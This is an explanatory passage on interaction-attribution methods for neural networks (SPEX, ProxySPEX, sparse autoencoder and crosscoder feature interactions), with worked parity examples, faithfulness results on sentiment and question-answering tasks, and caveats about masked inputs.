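SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, uses sparsity to search for interactions among hundreds of inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the network's output as a sum of parity terms, one for each set of inputs:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · F(T), with one term for each set T.

Here S is the set of unmasked inputs. F(T) is added if an even number of the inputs in T are unmasked and subtracted if an odd number are. This is called a Fourier sum. Every function of the maskings can be written as such a sum in exactly one way, and SPEX searches for the large terms.

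Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. The next table gives made-up outputs of a sentiment network when different combinations of three of the sentence's words are masked. Each row pairs a combination with its opposite, in which the masked words are unmasked and vice versa.

| Unmasked words | Output | Unmasked in the opposite | Output | Half the sum | Half the difference |
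|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | all three | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| never | −3 | fails, impress | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| fails | −3 | never, impress | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| impress | 3 | never, fails | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Switching every word between masked and unmasked changes the sign of each term whose set has an odd number of words and leaves the other terms unchanged. Half the sum of the outputs before and after the switch therefore contains only the terms of even-sized sets, and half the difference contains only those of odd-sized sets. In the top row, where every word is masked, half the sum is 2 and half the difference is −1.

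The other rows show which words the sets contain. Unmasking "never" flips the sign of every term whose set includes "never". The half-sum flips from 2 to −2 for "never" and for "fails" but stays at 2 for "impress", so its set is "never" and "fails". The half-difference flips only for "impress". The whole function is therefore

2 × (sign for "never" and "fails") − 1 × (sign for "impress").

The first term is a double negative. The output is higher when both negating words are present or both are missing than when only one is present. The average double difference of a pair is always four times its parity term, here 8.

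With three words, this procedure uses all eight maskings, so it saves no runs. With 100 words, it takes 202 runs, two for the top row and two for each word, instead of about 10^30. But it works only if there is a single large term of each kind. If "never" and "impress" also had a term of 1, the half-sums would be 3, −3, −1 and 1. Their sizes no longer match, which shows that two terms are mixed together.

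### SPEX step by step

SPEX separates the terms by sorting them into more groups:

1. Draw eight random selections of the words. Every possible set of words then belongs to one of 2^8 = 256 groups, depending on whether it has an even or odd number of words in each selection. (The example used one selection, which contained all three words, and therefore had two groups.)
2. Run the network on 256 maskings built from these selections, and add and subtract the outputs to get the total of the terms in each group.
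3. Switch some of the words in all 256 maskings, and calculate the totals again. Repeat this with other words.
4. Carry out the first three steps two more times with new random selections.
5. For each group, use the changes of sign to work out which set dominates it.
6. Subtract the terms found from the totals of all the groups that contain them, and return to the previous step until no new terms appear.

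The last step matters because two large terms that share a group in one draw will probably be in different groups in another. Once SPEX finds one of them in the other draw, it can subtract that term from the group they shared and uncover the other.

Switching one word at a time, as in the example, would take 100 rounds for 100 words. SPEX needs only 40 because each round switches many words at once. The sign then shows whether the set contains an even or odd number of the switched words. Kang and colleagues choose which words to switch with a BCH code, a type of code for recovering messages from noisy transmissions. Here the noise comes from the small terms in a group, which can make some of the signs wrong. With their settings, decoding is guaranteed if the size of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. A pair is therefore guaranteed to be decoded with up to three wrong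 signs, but a set of five words only if every sign is correct.

The full procedure takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs for texts of 93 to 215 words, and 43,008 for texts of about 1,000 to 2,000 words. The number of runs grows slowly with length, but the procedure is inefficient for short texts. With the same settings, it takes 16,128 runs for an 11-word text, while running every possible masking would take only 2,048.

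Parity terms also work better than dividends when outputs are noisy, because averaging shrinks the errors in a parity term, whereas errors add up in a high-order dividend. Kang and colleagues had previously tried to recover sparse dividends directly, but they report that noise made this fail in practice.

The two descriptions can disagree about whether a function is sparse.

| Function of five inputs | Nonzero dividends | Nonzero parity terms |
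|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 32, each of size 1/32 |
| Parity | 31 | 2, including the constant |

Sparse dividends produce sparse parity terms only if their orders are low. A hundred dividends of order three produce at most 800 parity terms, but a single dividend of order 20 produces about a million tiny ones, so SPEX would miss that interaction.

### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. For film reviews, the output was DistilBERT's score for positive sentiment. The other two were question-answering datasets, which they used with a Llama language model with 3 billion parameters. DROP requires counting or sorting facts in a paragraph, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from several articles. For both, the output measured how likely the model was to repeat the answer it had given to the unmasked text.

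The table shows each method's faithfulness, which is the share of the variance in the outputs that it predicted on 10,000 new random maskings. The last column is for Faith-Banzhaf with scores for single inputs and pairs. Faith-Banzhaf is related to Faith-Shap but gives all maskings the same weight.

| Text | Inputs | SPEX | Best single-input method | Faith-Banzhaf with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
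| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX always beat the single-input methods, so interactions matter for these outputs. On shorter texts, it was about as faithful as the method that scores every pair of inputs. Its main advantage is on long texts, where Kang and colleagues couldn't run the pair method.

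SPEX's sparse approximations left 29% of the variance unexplained in the longest reviews, where they kept 82 terms on average, and about 45% in the DROP paragraphs. The unexplained part could consist of large terms that SPEX failed to decode, or of many small ones that no short list would capture.

SHAP had a faithfulness of −17 for the longest reviews, far below the 0 that predicting the average output would score. But this test is unfair to SHAP, which isn't designed to predict outputs for randomly masked inputs.

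SPEX's interactions could also be checked against human labels, because people had marked which sentences in HotpotQA are needed to answer each question. Its strongest interactions overlapped with the marked sentences more than those of Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf did. In one text of 128 sentences, its top third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that people marked a set of text without specifying how its parts combine logically. The overlap therefore supports SPEX's choice of sentences but can't confirm how the model combines them.

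### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of computation. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by assuming that interactions form a hierarchy, so that when three inputs have a large interaction term, the pairs among them do too. A search can then build up large sets of inputs from smaller ones.

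They checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 pictures with captions, running SPEX until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9. For each large term, they removed one input at a time from its set and counted how often the smaller set also had a large term. The average was over 80% in both tasks. SPEX doesn't assume a hierarchy, so the test was fair, but it covers only two tasks.

However, the hierarchy may be weaker evidence about the network than it seems, because part of it comes from describing ANDs with parity terms. When written as parity terms, an AND of three inputs has eight terms of equal size, one for each subset of the inputs. A network that computes only this AND would pass the test perfectly, even though it has no separate pairwise interactions.

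To use the hierarchy, ProxySPEX trains boosted decision trees to imitate the network on randomly masked inputs, as ProxySHAP later did. It then calculates the trees' parity terms exactly, keeps the largest, and refits their values to the network's outputs if this improves predictions.

The exact calculation starts at the ends of each tree and works back to the root. Where a branch splits on an input, half the sum of its two sides gives the terms without that input and half their difference gives the terms with it, the same arithmetic as in the "never fails" table.

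| Task | Model | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words |
| HotpotQA | Llama | 64–128 sentences |
| DROP | Llama | 256–512 words |
| Pictures with captions | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words |

(For the two Llama tasks, the main text of the paper names models with 8 billion parameters and its appendix names one with 3 billion.)

Butler and colleagues gave each method between 2 and 8 times n·log2(n) maskings, which is 4,096 to 16,384 runs for a 256-word review. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso with single inputs, and the gap grew with the number of runs. SPEX was competitive with the lasso only at the largest numbers of runs. On the reviews and the captioned pictures, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs. Total time fell by less, about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the pictures,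 because training the trees also takes time. About 200 terms were enough in both tasks.

Parity lacks the hierarchy. A tree grows by choosing the split that most improves its predictions, but in parity only the split on the last of its inputs helps, so the tree makes the earlier splits only by chance. With 100 inputs and a parity of five, the tree would have to choose four of the right inputs by chance before a split on the fifth improved its predictions.

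Butler and colleagues ran a test almost identical to this one. They built synthetic functions from ten random sets of five inputs, with a parity term for each set and no terms for its subsets. The boosted trees, which had done best on hierarchical functions, did poorly on these. SPEX is designed for such functions, since a parity of five inputs is one large term. Its guarantee still requires that no signs are wrong, because the five inputs in each set already reach the limit of five.

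Testing the trees on new maskings is a practical safeguard. If they predict the network's output badly, one possible reason is that the interactions are not hierarchical, and the extra runs that SPEX needs may be worthwhile. But the trees could score well overall and still miss one small parity interaction.

### Masked text is unlike real text

SPEX randomly replaces about half the words in a text with a marker for an unknown word. In a 100-word text, between 40 and 60 words remain in about 96% of the maskings. A reader would barely understand such a text, and a language model has probably seen few like it in training. Testing the model on these texts therefore involves the same kind of extrapolation that makes partial dependence unreliable for correlated inputs. High faithfulness shows that the formula predicts how the model reacts to texts full of gaps, but it doesn't guarantee that the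 same interactions matter in the original text.

Ren and colleagues argue that a well-trained classifier should cope with partly hidden inputs, because real objects are often partly hidden. Their argument is plausible for pictures but less so for sentences, where a missing "not" reverses the meaning. Zhang and colleagues mask a word by replacing its internal representation with values chosen to carry no information. This avoids inserting a strange marker but still leaves a gap in the sentence.

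Kang and colleagues also ran a test that stays closer to the original text. They used each method to choose a few inputs to mask, left the others in place, and measured how much the output changed. For long texts, masking the inputs that SPEX chose changed the output more than masking those chosen by single-input methods. Because most of the text stays intact, this test is better evidence about how the model treats the original text than faithfulness on random maskings.

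In the most convincing check, which uses no masks, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever may strain a muscle. The model had to judge whether "You should not pull the lever" is true, and it wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever".

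Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, then replaced the words with synonyms, which kept the text readable. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" barely changed the failure rate, but replacing all four words brought it close to zero. The result supports SPEX's choice of words but doesn't prove an interaction. For that, we would also need the failure rate after replacing only "pulling" and "lever", since those two words might account for the whole improvement.

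A Llama model with 3 billion parameters made the same mistake, answering correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about physical strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence contains a reason for the correct answer. The deletion also leaves readable text, but it tests the whole sentence rather than the interactions within it.

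### Attention heads and sparse autoencoder features

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX with attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text, as the inputs instead of words. They randomly switched off subsets of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of a Llama model and measured its accuracy on history questions. In deeper layers, interactions between heads, especially those within the same layer, accounted for more of the variation. Keeping the heads chosen with the fitted formula gave higher accuracy on new questions than keeping those chosen with the lasso, though there were only 111 new questions.

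A head can do several unrelated things, so an interaction between two heads is hard to describe. Sparse autoencoders provide units that are easier to name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a language model's activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, and rewrites them as a sum of a few "features" out of many thousands. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as a topic or a grammatical form. The features add up in the layer where the autoencoder reads them, but they can still interact in later layers, which are nonlinear.

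Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much sparse autoencoder features interact. For each text, they took the 16 most active features in one layer and removed random subsets of them, leaving everything else in the activations unchanged. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded a behaviour, such as whether the model gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. They fitted an additive formula to the results from 256 subsets, tested it on another 128, and measured interaction as the share of the variance that the formula failed to predict. Apart from fitting errors, this equals the interactions' share of the variance in functional ANOVA with fair coins, which is 1/3 for the AND network.

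Ma and colleagues compared the features with random mixtures of the same features that had the same total. In all 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours, the unexplained share was smaller for the features. For verb agreement in the Mistral model, it was 2% for the features and 12% for the mixtures. Readable features therefore made interactions weaker, at least compared with arbitrary units. They measured the interactions' share of the variance, so we can't tell from this result whether there were also fewer interactions.

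Adding pairs to the formula improved its ranking of the subsets in all 18 combinations, but the average rank correlation was already high and rose only from 0.978 to 0.996.

Interactions were much stronger when Ma and colleagues used features to steer a model. They added 16 published feature directions to the activations of a Llama model in 1,024 combinations and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions.

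| Formula | Variance left unexplained | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 64% | 0.59 |
| Single features and pairs | 39% | 0.78 |

Tests of each direction alone would predict the combinations badly, and even the pairs leave much unexplained. One possible reason for the difference is that steering adds features the text didn't activate, which may push the activations outside their usual range.

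### Crosscoder features

A crosscoder works like a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of many layers with one set of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines how these features interact at the hidden units of a small language model that writes children's stories. At each hidden unit, the feature with the largest contribution is called dominant. The interaction measure is the size of the other features' contributions multiplied by the strength of the unit's output weights.

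In a standard crosscoder, the dominant feature at a hidden unit supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution, so the features did not separate the computation. Adding a penalty on the other features' contributions during training raised the dominant share to 60% and barely increased the error in reconstructing the activations. Raising the share to 80% increased that error by about 20%.

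The researchers also tested giving each hidden unit in the model's second layer only its dominant feature. With a standard crosscoder, this kept 10% of the full feature set's performance. With a moderate penalty, it kept 63%. A stronger penalty made the dominant feature matter even more, but the full set then recovered only half as much of the model's performance as it did with the standard crosscoder.

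Like NID, the measure ignores where the hidden unit's activation function bends. A dominant share of 30% therefore shows that many features contribute to a unit, but not how strongly they interact there. Ma and colleagues' method avoids this problem by measuring outputs, but it covers only 16 features at a time.
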